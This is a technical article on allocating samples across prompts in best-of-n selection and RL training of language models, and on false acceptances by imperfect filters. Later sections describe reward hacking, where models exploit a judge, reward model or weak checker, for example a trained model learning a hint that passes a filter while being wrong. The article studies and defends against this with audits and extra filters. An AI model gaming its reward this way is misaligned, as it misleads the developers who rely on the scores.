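Suppose a prompt's response scores are normally distributed. Keeping every response in the top 10% raises the mean score by 1.755 standard deviations. This takes 10 raw samples per kept response on average and gives a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Best-of-16 raises the mean by almost the same amount, 1.766 standard deviations, with a lower KL divergence of 1.84 nats, but it needs 16 raw samples per kept response.

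Best-of-16 needs more samples than the threshold because it keeps exactly one response from each group, while an average group contains 1.6 responses in the top 10%. Its KL divergence is lower because it also keeps a response from the roughly 19% of groups that have none in the top 10%. The threshold excludes every response below the top 10%, which adds a lot of KL divergence for the resulting increase in the mean.

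The next table adds a version of each rule adjusted to match the other's KL divergence. The last column gives the smallest KL divergence at which any method could raise the mean as much. For a rise of d standard deviations, this is d²/2, the KL divergence produced by shifting the whole distribution upwards without changing its shape.

| Rule | Rise in mean score | Raw samples per kept response | KL cost, nats | Lowest possible KL cost |
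|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 10 | 2.30 | 1.54 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.77 | 16 | 1.84 | 1.56 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.54 | 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| Top 16% | 1.52 | 6.3 | 1.84 | 1.16 |

With 10 raw samples per kept response, the threshold raises the mean score by 0.22 standard deviations more than best-of-n does, so it suits a developer who is short of compute. When both methods have a KL divergence of 1.84 nats from the original model, best-of-n raises the mean by 0.24 standard deviations more, so it suits a developer who wants to stay close to that model. Both calculations assume the scores are accurate, but strong selection also favours responses whose scores are too high.

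The threshold also loses some of its advantage if the developer has to estimate where the top 10% begins from a few samples of the same prompt. Keeping the best 2 of 20 raises the mean by 1.64 standard deviations, and keeping the best 1 of 10 is the same as best-of-10.

### Giving each sample to the prompt that gains most

Ranking more candidates has diminishing returns. The table shows the expected best score among n candidates, in standard deviations above the mean.

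| Candidates | Expected best score | Gain from the last doubling | KL cost, nats | Kept responses from 1,024 raw samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 256 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.39 | 1.20 | 128 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.34 | 1.84 | 64 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.30 | 2.50 | 32 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.27 | 3.17 | 16 |

Going from 32 to 64 candidates on one prompt raises the expected best reward by 0.27 standard deviations. The same 32 samples could take eight other prompts from four candidates to eight, raising it by 0.39 on each. Meta's 2023 Llama 2 paper used an early version of this reasoning. It plotted the maximum and median reward against the number of samples and treated the gap as the potential gain from rejection sampling. Because the plot averaged over prompts, it could help in choosing one sample count for all of them but could not show which prompts would benefit most from more samples.

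The developer can make that choice with a greedy procedure. The developer calculates how much one more sample would raise the expected best score on each prompt, gives a sample to the prompt with the largest gain, recalculates that prompt's gain, and repeats until the budget runs out. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) prove in *AdaBoN* that, for any score distribution with a finite mean, each further sample on a prompt raises the expected best score by no more than the previous one did. If the distributions are known, the greedy procedure therefore gives the highest total expected best score of any allocation fixed in advance.

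With a pass-or-fail score, the gain from a prompt's next sample after n earlier ones is p(1 − p)^n, the chance that it is the first to pass. For the worked set, the greedy procedure divides 256 samples into 4, 21, 62 and 169, from the easiest prompt to the hardest. This raises the expected number of prompts with at least one accepted response from 3.24 under equal allocation to 3.52. With 32 samples, the procedure allocates 3, 11, 18 and 0. The hardest prompt gets nothing until the other three have received a total of 66 samples, because its first sample has only a 0.5% chance of passing.

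With normally distributed scores, the gain depends on how much a prompt's scores vary, not on their average. If one prompt has twice the standard deviation of another, the greedy procedure gives it 21 samples out of a shared budget of 32. A prompt whose responses are all similarly bad gets few samples, since extra samples would hardly help. Multiplying a prompt's gains by a weight would favour it for other reasons, such as its importance in the training objective.

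### Shared thresholds and per-prompt selection

A shared threshold keeps every response above a certain score, whichever prompt it answers, while a per-prompt rule keeps the k best responses to each prompt. The difference matters most on hard prompts. Suppose scores average 1 on an easy prompt and −1 on a hard prompt, both with a standard deviation of 1, and each prompt gets 64 raw samples.

| Rule | Kept, easy prompt | Their average score | Kept, hard prompt | Their average score |
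|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every response above 2 | 10.2 | 2.5 | 0.09 | 2.3 |
| Best 4 per prompt | 4 | 2.9 | 4 | 0.9 |

The shared threshold holds both prompts to one standard but almost removes the hard prompt from the dataset, because only one in 741 responses to it passes. The resulting KL divergence is 1.84 nats on the easy prompt and 6.61 on the hard one. Keeping the best four responses to each prompt applies the same selection pressure to both, with a KL divergence of at most ln 16, or 2.77 nats. However, the hard prompt's examples are then mostly worse than responses the developer discards on the easy prompt. Training on them teaches the model to imitate its own better attempts, which may still be poor.

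A shared threshold also assumes that scores mean the same thing on different prompts. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, found large differences in median reward across 100 prompts with the same reward model. Reward models learn mainly from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so a score of 2 can represent different quality on different prompts. When it does, a shared threshold partly selects prompts that happen to score high.

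Correctness is easier to compare across prompts. A pipeline with an answer checker can discard incorrect responses, then rank the correct ones within each prompt and keep at most k. Responses to hard prompts must still be correct, but they aren't ranked against responses to prompts that the score favours.

### Adaptive best-of-n

Greedy allocation requires the score distributions, which a developer has to estimate, and Raman and colleagues do this with a pilot. Their simplest example has two prompts with pass rates of 0.95 and 0.05 and a total of 50 samples. With equal allocation, an average of 1.72 prompts get at least one passing sample. A pilot of 10 samples per prompt, with the remaining 30 going to a prompt without a pass, raises this average to 1.87. Greedy allocation based on the true rates would use 2 samples on the easier prompt and 48 on the harder one and reach 1.91, so the pilot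 achieves most of the possible gain.

The full method, AdaBoN, handles continuous scores from a reward model. It draws a pilot set of samples for each prompt, smooths the observed scores into an estimated distribution, simulates further draws from that distribution, and allocates the rest of the budget greedily. It needs only two rounds of generation. In the main experiment, five prompts shared 600 samples. The pilot used 90 for each prompt, so only the remaining 150 could be divided unevenly among the prompts.

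Raman and colleagues tested 12 combinations of language model and reward model, each on 50 batches of prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. They measured how often AdaBoN's five best scores totaled more than those from equal allocation, counting ties as half. The median over batches ranged from 0.54 to 0.62, depending on the combination. On average, AdaBoN used 120 samples per prompt and matched equal allocations of up to about 150. Raman and colleagues describe it as competitive with budgets 20% larger.

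That measure overstates the saving, because equal allocation would also sometimes match a larger budget by luck. But the win rates suggest a similar saving. If high scores become rarer roughly exponentially and the prompts have similar spreads, a win rate of 0.58 over five prompts corresponds to about 18% more samples. The weakest results came from a combination whose score distributions mostly had a long lower tail. With such a distribution, most responses already score near the top, so drawing more samples adds little.

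Win rates rose by as much as 0.15 as the batch grew from 3 to 20 prompts. Larger batches let the method move samples among more prompts, but they also average out more of the noise. Under the same assumptions, this averaging alone would raise the win rate from 0.56 to 0.66, even if the advantage per prompt stayed the same. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the allocation works better in large batches.

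### Stopping when a response is good enough

A developer can also save samples on a single prompt by stopping early. Kalayci and colleagues treat this as the Pandora's box problem, in which each box costs c to open and contains a random reward. If the score distribution is known, the best rule is to stop at the first score above a threshold τ, chosen so that

E[max(score − τ, 0)] = c.

At this threshold, τ, the expected improvement from one more sample equals the penalty for drawing it. With normal scores and a penalty of 0.01 standard deviations per sample, τ is 1.94. Sampling until a score exceeds τ takes 38 draws on average and gives an expected score of 2.32. Best-of-n needs about 60 draws to reach the same expected score.

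This is another form of the earlier trade-off between samples and KL. Accepting the first response above τ produces the same distribution as keeping every response above τ. In the example, the filter keeps the top 2.6% of responses, which gives a KL divergence of 3.64 nats, compared with 3.11 for best-of-60.

When the score distribution is unknown, Kalayci and colleagues estimate the stopping threshold from the scores seen so far. They stop only when the best score exceeds an upper confidence bound on that threshold, so sampling continues while the estimate is uncertain. To make scores comparable between prompts, they rescale them relative to an estimate of each prompt's 99th percentile. On two sets of chat prompts, the method matched best-of-n's reward with 15–35% fewer samples on average.

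Drawing one response at a time leaves graphics processors underused. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, use at most two batches and decide the size of the second from the scores in the first. They convert each score to a rank u, the probability that a new response to the same prompt would score lower. If the best response so far has rank u, then N more samples raise the best rank by an average of

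N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1).

The expected improvement from eight more samples is 0.032 at u = 0.9 but only 0.0015 at u = 0.98. The method draws a second batch only if the improvement justifies the extra samples and waiting time.

Jacobson and colleagues simulated the method on stored scores from 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set. With no penalty for waiting time, it used 10.1% fewer samples than best-of-40 for the same average rank. Knowing the ranks almost exactly would have raised the reduction to 25.0%, so estimation error removed more than half of the benefit. Unlimited one-at-a-time sampling with a known distribution would use 48.75% fewer samples. These figures are relevant to building a dataset offline, where total compute matters more than the delay on any one prompt.

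Rank-based stopping, however, does not move samples towards hard prompts. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, whether its responses are good or bad, so with accurate ranks and equal costs the rule uses the same average number of samples on each. It saves samples only by stopping after lucky draws. Jacobson and colleagues note that ranks optimize relative performance on each prompt, and that maximizing average accuracy requires the original scores. A developer who wants to correct an imbalance between prompts needs to allocate samples using marginal gains in those scores, or explicit weights.

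### Samples per problem or more updates

In reinforcement learning, samples also compete with training updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this trade using about 120,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 processors. They write the total number of raw samples as

C = B × n × M,

where B is the number of problems per update, n the number of samples per problem and M the number of updates. With 32 problems per update and a budget of a million samples, n = 8 allows about 3,900 updates, while n = 512 allows only 61.

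The main experiments trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model with GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. B ranged from 32 to 1,024 and n from 8 to 2,048, subject to a limit on B × n. The learning rate grew with the square root of B × n, which worked better in a preliminary test than a fixed rate or linear scaling. Penalties on KL divergence and on loss of randomness helped on the easy set but made training unstable on the hard set, so the hard runs had neither.

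| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of the original model in 16 tries | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.0625 |
| Training problems | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Largest batch, B × n | 65,536 | 16,384 |
| Largest useful n, with B = 32 | 512 | below 512 |
| Variation in validation reward from changing n | 9.2% | 3.1% |
| Variation in validation reward from changing B | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Gain that needs the larger n | solving a problem in all 4 tries | solving a problem in at least 1 of 4 tries |

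For each n, Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to validation reward as a function of compute, C, then found which n gave the highest reward at each budget. With small n, reward rose quickly but levelled off early, so larger n gave higher reward at larger budgets. The best n rose with compute and then levelled off. A second S-shaped curve, relating the log of the best n to log C, fitted this pattern on both sets. On the easy set, no n up to 2,048 improved on n = 512. Measuring compute in generated tokens instead of samples gave nearly the same curve.

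Cheng and colleagues explain that the limit is lower on the hard set, even though a prompt with a low pass rate needs many samples for one success, because large groups use much of the budget on problems that still give no signal, whereas small groups allow more updates on problems within the model's reach. The best group size depends on what the developer wants to improve. Larger groups helped the model solve more of the hard problems at least once, but smaller groups were better for solving a problem every time. On problems that the original model had failed in all 128 attempts, consistency was best at n = 64, although larger groups still improved the chance of solving a problem at least once.

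When hardware fixes the total batch size, raising n, the number of samples per problem, leaves room for fewer problems. On the easy set with 8,192 samples per update, short runs did best with many problems and few samples each, while long runs did best with fewer problems and more samples each. The hard set showed no steady trend. Cheng and colleagues suggest that with too few hard problems per update, those that give early successes can dominate the rest of training. They advise choosing n based on the compute budget, using the smallest number of problems per update that keeps training stable, and devoting the rest of the budget to more updates.

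A simple theory predicts the opposite preference. For a single problem in which the model adjusts each response's probability separately, the error after t updates has an upper bound of the form a/(nt) + b/t. More samples reduce only the first term, while more updates reduce both. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, in which an update that helps on one problem can hurt on another. Even on the easy set, some problems that the original model solved at least 30% of the time ended with pass rates near zero. At equal compute, n = 128 left fewer such problems than n = 8 and spread the improvement more evenly.

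Cheng and colleagues also tested keeping fewer responses. They drew 256 samples per problem and used all of them to calculate the group's average reward, but trained on a random 64. This worked about as well as drawing only 64 and training on all of them, and worse than training on all 256. Random trimming therefore saved training time but wasted most of the sampling. They conclude that large groups help mainly through broader exploration. But training on more samples also reduces noise in the gradient itself, and this test does not separate the two effects.

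Larger groups also give hard problems more weight in GRPO's objective, so some of the improvement in solving these problems at least once may come from the extra weight rather than the extra samples.

The general pattern held for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and two other training algorithms, but the best n varied. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the limit fell to 256, and n = 512 led to overfitting. On their easy sets, the Qwen3 and Llama models had stopped improving on validation problems, or had got worse, by n = 128. Developers can therefore expect the best n to rise with compute, but they can't assume that 512 is the right target for their own setup.

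Every problem in a given run had the same n, so the study did not test uneven allocation. Its hard set does show how much extra sampling it takes to raise n for all hard problems, including those that never pass. A rule that gives extra samples only to problems with some recorded successes might make larger groups worthwhile, because it would avoid much of that extra sampling.

### A small-model comparison of 5 and 64 samples

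In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared only two group sizes, 5 and 64, on a 1-billion-parameter model. They sampled 64 answers to each problem in a large set of grade-school mathematics problems. Problems with at least 16 correct answers formed the easy pool, and those with at most 8 formed the hard pool. They trained on 10,000 problems from each pool and continued all runs until validation accuracy stopped improving.

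Final accuracy was similar for both group sizes on both sets. Models learned more from each training problem with groups of 64, but needed much less compute to reach comparable accuracy with groups of 5. The advantage of small groups was clearest on the hard set, measured by the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight tries.

The number of mixed groups per sample, meaning groups with both a pass and a failure, helps explain this. At a pass rate of 0.05, a group of 5 is mixed 23% of the time and a group of 64 is mixed 96% of the time. But 64 samples make almost 13 groups of 5, and on average about 2.9 of those are mixed. Small groups give about three times as many usable groups for the same sampling budget, spread over more problems. At a pass rate of 0.005, they give only about 15% more.

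As in Cheng and colleagues' *IsoCompute Playbook*, small groups led at low budgets. The final results differ, since Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups reached a higher plateau. Differences in model size, problem difficulty or learning rate could explain this. Bansal and colleagues kept the learning rate and every other setting the same for both group sizes. Cheng and colleagues' square-root rule would have given the runs with 64 samples a learning rate 3.6 times higher, which might have made them faster and perhaps better.

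A developer can check which pattern applies by training with a small and a large group size on the same problems, adjusting the learning rate for each, and plotting validation accuracy against total raw samples. If the curves have not crossed by the end of the budget, the smaller group is better for that run. The comparison should use the accuracy measure that matters for the final model, because average accuracy and the chance of at least one success can favour different group sizes.

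## Finding and limiting false acceptances on hard prompts

Extra samples on a hard prompt help only if the responses that pass the filter have the quality it is supposed to test. Even when the filter is accurate, many of them may lack that quality because good responses to hard prompts are rare, just as most positive results from an accurate test for a very rare disease are false.

### How the false share depends on the pass rate

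Suppose that a share s of the model's responses to a prompt is good, that the filter accepts all of these, and that it also accepts a fraction f of the bad ones. The good share of the accepted responses is then

s / (s + (1 − s)f).

Suppose a filter accepts every good response and a fraction f = 0.01 of bad ones. If a fraction s of the sampled responses are good, then 99% of accepted responses are good at s = 0.5, 50% at s = 0.01 and 9% at s = 0.001. The filter's error rates are the same in all three cases, but as good responses become rarer, bad ones make up more of what it accepts.

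A developer usually knows the pass rate p rather than s. False acceptances make up (1 − s)f of the raw samples, which is at most f, so their share of the accepted responses is at most f/p, and almost exactly f/p on hard prompts. The bound holds even if the filter also rejects some good responses. The table applies the exact formula to the worked set.

| | False share, f = 0.001 | False share, f = 0.004 |
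|---|---|---|
| Pass rate 0.8 | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Pass rate 0.2 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Pass rate 0.05 | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| Pass rate 0.005 | 20% | 80% |
| Whole dataset, equal allocation | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Whole dataset, equal quotas | 5.6% | 22% |

Equal quotas raise the share of false acceptances in the whole dataset about twentyfold, because the hardest prompt supplies as many examples as each of the others.

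Drawing more samples for a prompt does not raise the expected share of its accepted responses that are good. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact chance that n samples yield at least one accepted response and that a random pick from those accepted is good. This chance is the good share multiplied by 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a sample is accepted. For the hardest prompt with f = 0.004, it rises from 5.5% at 64 samples to 20% at 1,024, and no budget can raise it above 20%.

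The value of f also differs between prompts and models. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's failures are probably closer to correct, so weak tests miss more of them. The stronger model can still have the cleaner accepted set. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, correct programs would make up 88% of the weak model's accepted set and 97% of the strong model's. Because f varies by model, developers should remeasure it whenever the model changes.

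### Resampling until a program passes

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of programming tasks. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They used the original tests as the filter and much larger test suites to check whether the accepted programs were correct. A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs was incorrect. Even with unlimited resampling, several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

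The share of acceptances that were false also rose with the number of attempts. The model solved easy tasks within a few tries, so later acceptances came mostly from hard tasks. A pipeline that samples in rounds should show the same pattern, with the highest share of false acceptances in the last rounds.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false acceptance a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best cap on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with free computation. At this penalty, an accepted response has positive expected value only if the good share exceeds 80%, which by the formula above requires a pass rate of about 5f or more. This break-even rule is more useful than the five-attempt cap, because the models are old and a subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect.

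### Four kinds of error

The damage from a false acceptance depends on whether training can make it more common. Let h be the probability of an accepted bad response, so that p = s + h when every good response passes. Training on log p then follows

∇log p = (s/p)∇log s + (h/p)∇log h.

The two weights are the good share and the false share.

If the filter errs at random, h = f(1 − s), and the expression reduces to (1 − f)∇s/p. Training still moves towards good responses, but less strongly than with a perfect filter. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar result for reinforcement learning. The outcome depends on J, the fraction of good responses that the filter accepts minus the fraction of bad ones. Training improves the model if J is positive, does nothing on average if it is zero, and makes the model worse if it is negative. With f = 0.01 and s = 0.001, J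 is 0.99 even though 91% of the accepted responses are bad. These results apply to averages over many fresh samples, but a model that trains for several epochs on one accepted response will learn it whether it is good or bad.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors while training an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP. Reversing the results of entire groups 20% of the time lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and doing so 30% of the time lowered it by about two. Reversing individual responses was more harmful. At a 10% error rate, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864 with individual reversals and to 0.891 with whole-group reversals. The whole-group test is also milder on hard prompts because, with pass-or-fail rewards, reversing a group of eight failures gives eight passes, which still provide no gradient. Reversing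 individual responses 10% of the time puts at least one false pass in 57% of such groups.

Wrong reference answers cause a different problem, because the filter then accepts only bad responses. Prompts with wrong references also seem hard, since a model rarely gives the particular wrong answer in the key. If 2% of a pool has wrong references and another 8% is truly hard, a fifth of the low-pass-rate prompts have wrong references. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes one that replaced reference answers with the model's own common mistakes. Replacing 10% of them lowered performance by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8.

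An answer checker also accepts correct answers that the model reached by wrong reasoning, and Tong and colleagues did not check the reasoning steps in DART-Math. The risk depends on the answer format. Suppose that 0.5% of responses solve a problem properly and the rest guess uniformly at random from the possible answers. Only 2% of the accepted responses would be properly solved if the problem had four answer choices, compared with 83% if the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999. The multiple-choice problem would also have a pass rate of about 0.25, so it would not look hard.

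Finally, a response can exploit a learned reward model or judge. When the filter repeatedly accepts responses that share some feature, such as an opening phrase, training can make that feature more common. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the judge tended to approve them.

### Selecting by score as the number of samples grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for studying overoptimization in 2022. They replaced human judgement with a large "gold" reward model, trained a smaller proxy model on its preferences, and selected responses by proxy score while tracking the gold score. As selection became stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell, which is the effect called overoptimization.

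The best number of samples depends on the prompt. Suppose that 1% of responses to every prompt exploit the reward model and score highest, good responses score next highest, and the other bad responses score lowest. If a fraction s of the responses to a prompt are good, best-of-n returns a good one with probability 0.99^n − (0.99 − s)^n.

| Good responses, s | Best n | Chance of a good response at best n | At n = 64 | At n = 256 |
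|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 96% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 14 | 83% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 35 | 59% | 51% | 8% |
| 0.005 | 81 | 15% | 15% | 6% |

The hardest prompt needs the most samples but still has the worst result. Once n is large, choosing at random among the exploits and the good responses would return a good one a third of the time, which is better than ranking by score does here.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the turning point the hacking threshold. In one experiment, they used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only at the top of its range. With errors in the top 5%, a softer selection rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, starting at about 50 samples. They also trained small proxy models on a gold model's preferences and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800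 prompts. In the runs where overoptimization appeared, tuning n or the softness of selection recovered the peak true reward.

Their tuning method needs true scores for a sample of responses. It searches for a single turning point because they claim that any bounded true reward has at most one. That claim is too general, since the curve would rise a second time if the very highest-scoring responses in the example above were good again.

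Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that any selection method can do badly when good responses are rare. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary responses, and let C measure how rare the desired responses are, with C = 1/s if the aim is to sample from all good ones. For any method and any C of at least 16, there is a case in which the true reward falls short by at least ¼√(Cε²). With a filter that is wrong on one response in 400, this lower bound is 0.06 at s = 0.05 and 0.18 at s = 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1.

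Huang and colleagues also propose a method that limits how much selection can favour rare responses. On GSM8K, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of their method did not fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern for best-of-n on GSM8K and steady improvement with another pessimistic rule. It is still necessary to check the scorer on the prompts in question. In Iyengar's data, choosing the response with the highest combined score from several reward models and judges gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH problems, compared with about 81% when judges only accepted or rejected responses. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the combined score gave 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge.

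### Errors that training does and does not amplify

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied naturally occurring errors in a preregistered experiment. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks, using either the original three or so tests per task or about a hundred extra ones. After 400 updates and five runs per version, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. About 48% of the 2,821 rewarded responses that failed the extra tests were truly wrong, and the rest reflected problems with the tests themselves. The rate of false acceptances stayed flat during training. The largest group of errors contained 55 different wrong programs that shared no trick the model could learn.

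In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to replace a sequence of digits, using a filter that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that passed the filter without being correct. After GRPO, the filter accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The model had already learned to use the hint about 30% of the time before GRPO, so the experiment shows how quickly training can increase the use of a known trick, not how often models find one.

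In a simpler simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the initial false share. Correctness improved when the share started at 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. These figures depend on the simulation, but a hard prompt with an 80% false share starts well above the level at which correctness fell throughout. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which models returned to failed tricks most readily when honest rewards were scarce, as they are on hard prompts.

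### When a second filter helps

If two filters each accept 1% of bad responses and their errors are independent, only 0.01% of bad responses pass both. At s = 0.001, adding the second filter raises the share of accepted responses that are good from 9% to 91%. If half the bad responses that pass the first filter also pass the second, the share rises only to 17%.

Judge models share many errors. Iyengar examined eight judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems. A single judge accepted about half of these answers. A third of the answers were accepted by at least six judges, compared with the roughly 15% expected if the judges were independent. Taking a majority of nine judge calls instead of one increased the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, it reduced that acceptance by a quarter and raised final accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points. A majority vote improves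 the accepted set only if it lowers the acceptance rate of bad responses relative to that of good ones.

The second filter should therefore work differently from the first. A program could check a mathematical answer by substitution while a judge reads the reasoning. The second filter must also separate good from bad responses to the same prompt. On software tasks, Iyengar found that a judge ranked a random correct attempt above a random wrong one 79% of the time across tasks but only 75% of the time within a task, because part of its apparent skill came from recognizing easy tasks. For this reason, Xiong, Liu and colleagues train a step checker on alternatives from the same point in a solution (*Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, 2026).

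A second check examines only accepted responses, so it adds little computing on hard prompts, where it matters most. If one check takes as much computing as one raw sample, checking adds 0.5% to the computing used for sampling at a pass rate of 0.005 and 80% at a pass rate of 0.8. Developers can use the check on hard prompts and skip it on most easy ones.

### Audits, caps and softer weights

An audit checks accepted responses against a more reliable source, such as a human expert or a much larger test suite. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the training record can replace an audit. If the filter's verdicts are the only evidence of correctness, the record looks the same whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong.

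The audit should sample each pass-rate band separately. A random sample of 400 accepted responses from the worked set under equal allocation would include about two from the hardest prompt. Checking 100 from each of four bands takes the same effort, about 33 hours at five minutes each. If 20 of the 100 in a band are bad, the 95% interval for that band's false share is about 13–29%. If none are, the share is probably below 3%. Zhang tested a less laborious audit that ran extra tests on 16 samples per task before training. Its results had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the later false acceptances. Repairing the worst test suites first would therefore prevent many errors.

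Audits can also correct training directly. Moya and colleagues used the audited errors to push the model away from similar responses. The model's responses were correct 97.2% of the time when they audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. In another study in the survey, preventing collapse required a trusted filter at every second update, so the amount of checking needed varies widely with the error.

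Caps limit false acceptances from prompts that the model cannot solve. With f = 0.001, a cap of 64 samples gives such a prompt a 6% chance of at least one false acceptance, and a cap of 2,048 gives it an 87% chance. Caps also leave some hard prompts that the model can solve with no accepted response.

When the data comes from a filter alone, each prompt's KL cost is −ln p, so a ceiling on that cost sets a minimum pass rate. With f = 0.001, keeping the false share below 10% requires a ceiling of 4.6 nats, which corresponds to a pass rate of 0.01. A ceiling on the trained model's divergence also limits memorization and exploits, but it limits real progress too. At 3 nats, the pass rate on the hardest prompt could rise from 0.005 to at most about 0.68. Measuring this divergence takes many samples per prompt.

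Softer weights keep hard prompts in training but reduce their influence. One option is to multiply the usual weight, 1/p, by the estimated share of good responses, about 1 − f/p. With f = 0.004, the hardest prompt's weight falls from 200 to 40, while the weight at p = 0.05 falls only from 20 to 18. GVM-RAFT's regulariser also holds back nearly impossible prompts, but it depends on the pass rate and doesn't account for the filter's accuracy. Softer weights weaken good and bad responses within a prompt equally, so they don't change the proportion of bad ones. A study in the survey gives indirect support for softer weights. Its checker had only 25–39% precision, yet it improved training when used to weight votes and hurt training when used as a strict filter.

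Developers who filter with a reward model should also reset its threshold when they change the model that generates the answers. Iyengar compared a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of 19 reward models. After he set the threshold separately for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only nine.

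### What to log

For every raw sample, the log should contain the prompt, model version, sampling settings, position in the sampling order, final answer, score, and each filter's version and verdict. For every prompt, it should also contain the counts that a quota already requires, the reference answer's source, and the prompt's weight in the loss. Audit results and KL should be grouped by the same pass-rate bands. Rejected responses need auditing too, because Gupta and Joshi cite a check of 226,000 rejected responses that found 38.5% of them were correct.

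| Failure | Sign in the log | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Random checker errors | Verdicts change when the same filter runs again | Repeat the check several times |
| Wrong reference answer | Few passes, while rejected responses agree on another answer | Solve the problem independently |
| Right answer by wrong reasoning | Pass rate close to the chance of guessing | Read the steps or change the numbers in the problem |
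| Exploited judge or reward model | Reward rises without a gain on trusted tests, and accepted responses share an odd feature | Remove that feature and score again |
| Errors shared between filters | Filters agree, but the audit finds many bad responses | Add a filter of a different kind |
| False rejections | Correct answers appear among the rejected responses | Compare formats and repair the checker |
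| Too many samples on one prompt | Late acceptances fail the audit more often than early ones | Lower the cap and compare |

### Do these limits remove the most useful prompts?

Hard prompts can be the most useful for training, and the gains from DART-Math came from giving them more examples, even though nobody had checked the reasoning in those examples. Zhang also found almost no harm from natural test errors. A developer therefore has little reason to drop prompts merely because their pass rates are low. But most DART-Math questions had pass rates above 2%, and Zhang's result comes from MBPP, where tasks are short and simple, so neither result covers prompts like the hardest one in the worked set.

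Limits should depend on f/p, the false share of accepted samples, rather than on p alone. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.005 can have full weight if its filter is a proof checker that almost never accepts an invalid proof, but not if it is a judge with f = 0.004, because 80% of the accepted samples would be false. A better filter would then help more than additional samples, and if none is available, the developer can postpone the prompt. If the pass rate later rises to 0.05 through real improvement and f stays the same, the false share falls to about 8%. More false acceptances would also raise the pass rate, so a new audit should confirm that the false share has fallen before the prompt regains its full weight.
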